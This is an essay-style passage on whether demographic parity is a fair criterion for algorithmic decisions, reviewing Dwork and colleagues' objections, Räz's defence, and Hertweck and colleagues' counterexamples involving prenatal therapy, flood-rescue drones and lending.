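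Whether a rule is lawful doesn't settle whether it is fair, so the moral case for demographic parity needs separate arguments. Dwork and colleagues credit parity with preventing decision-makers from using proxies to give one group a lower rate of favourable decisions. But they also describe three ways decisions can satisfy parity and still treat individuals badly.

An employer can satisfy demographic parity while choosing the wrong people from a group, either by deliberately picking unqualified members or through ignorance. Suppose that the most talented members of a minority tend to study engineering, while those of the majority study economics. A firm that looks for economists in both groups may hire equal shares of each and still miss the minority's best candidates. The firm makes this mistake because it ignores group membership, so the example also counts against fairness through unawareness.

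Parity between groups does not guarantee parity between their subgroups. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women as applicants, and hires all the white women and all the Black men. It hires half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women. Dwork and colleagues also warn that an advertiser can show an advertisement equally to two groups and still get responses mostly from one of them.

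In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examines these arguments and those of another influential paper, finds the case against parity "rather weak", and argues that parity has a distinctive role among fairness definitions. One reason to agree is that Dwork and colleagues' examples show only that parity does not guarantee fairness. An employer can satisfy parity and still choose the best candidates in each group by using separate thresholds. Other definitions can also miss unfair treatment of subgroups. A harder objection to answer is that when base rates differ between groups, parity requires even an employer with perfect information to make some wrong decisions.

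### When parity might be justified

A common answer is that parity is right when the difference between groups comes from mismeasurement or injustice. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the labels untrustworthy. Hertweck and colleagues work out this position by separating people's innate potential, the abilities they develop, and the measurements a decision-maker sees. Groups with equal potential can have different measurements because the measurements are biased or because their members' lives have been different.

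They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which women have worse repayment records than men. Lenders may have been more lenient with men who paid late, so the records make equally reliable women look less reliable. Or women may find it harder to repay because more of them are raising children alone. In either case, women are not responsible for the difference.

The two causes have different consequences for a lender. If the records are wrong, a model that satisfies parity may also predict true repayment better, and the loss of accuracy measured on the old labels is misleading. Johndrow and Lum made a similar argument about rearrests. If women really are less able to repay, the loss of accuracy is real. Approving more of them means more defaults, and either the lender or the borrowers must bear the cost.

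Not every difference in people's lives is unjust. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of reading bedtime stories to children, which may affect the children's abilities and may be more common in some cultures than others. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them, so they might object to this one. Other philosophers see nothing unjust in it. A developer would therefore need a theory of justice as well as data to decide whether parity is required.

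The most plausible version of the view is that demographic parity is required if and only if groups have equal potential and either mismeasurement or injustice has made them look different. Hertweck and colleagues use counterexamples to argue that this condition is neither sufficient nor necessary.

In the first case, every unborn child would have the same risk of a severe disorder if conditions were equal. Discrimination has forced mothers from one group to live near polluting factories, so their children have the disorder more often. A therapy before birth cures the disorder but causes regular migraines, and a test identifies the affected children perfectly. The group exposed to pollution will receive the therapy more often, which violates demographic parity. Although the original difference came from injustice, equalising the rates would benefit nobody, because it would mean withholding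 the cure from a child who needs it or giving a healthy child a therapy that causes migraines.

The second counterexample concerns rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other in the suburbs, because people slightly prefer neighbours from their own group. A drone can save more people in the city, so a system that maximises lives saved gives the city group perhaps ten times the chance of rescue. No injustice or mismeasurement caused this difference, but everyone needs rescue equally, and living in a suburb makes nobody less deserving of it. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the system should move towards parity, even if it then saves fewer lives. They admit that this example is less conclusive than the first and favour a compromise over exact parity.

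The examples differ in who benefits from a favourable decision. Everyone in a flood wants to be rescued, but only some children are better off with the therapy. Loans fall in between, because an applicant who would repay is better off with a loan, while one who would default may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. Equal rates are therefore easier to defend for showing people a job advertisement, which harms almost nobody, than for approving loans. A lender that wants equal approval rates can reduce the harm by offering smaller loans or easier terms to borrowers who are likely to struggle.
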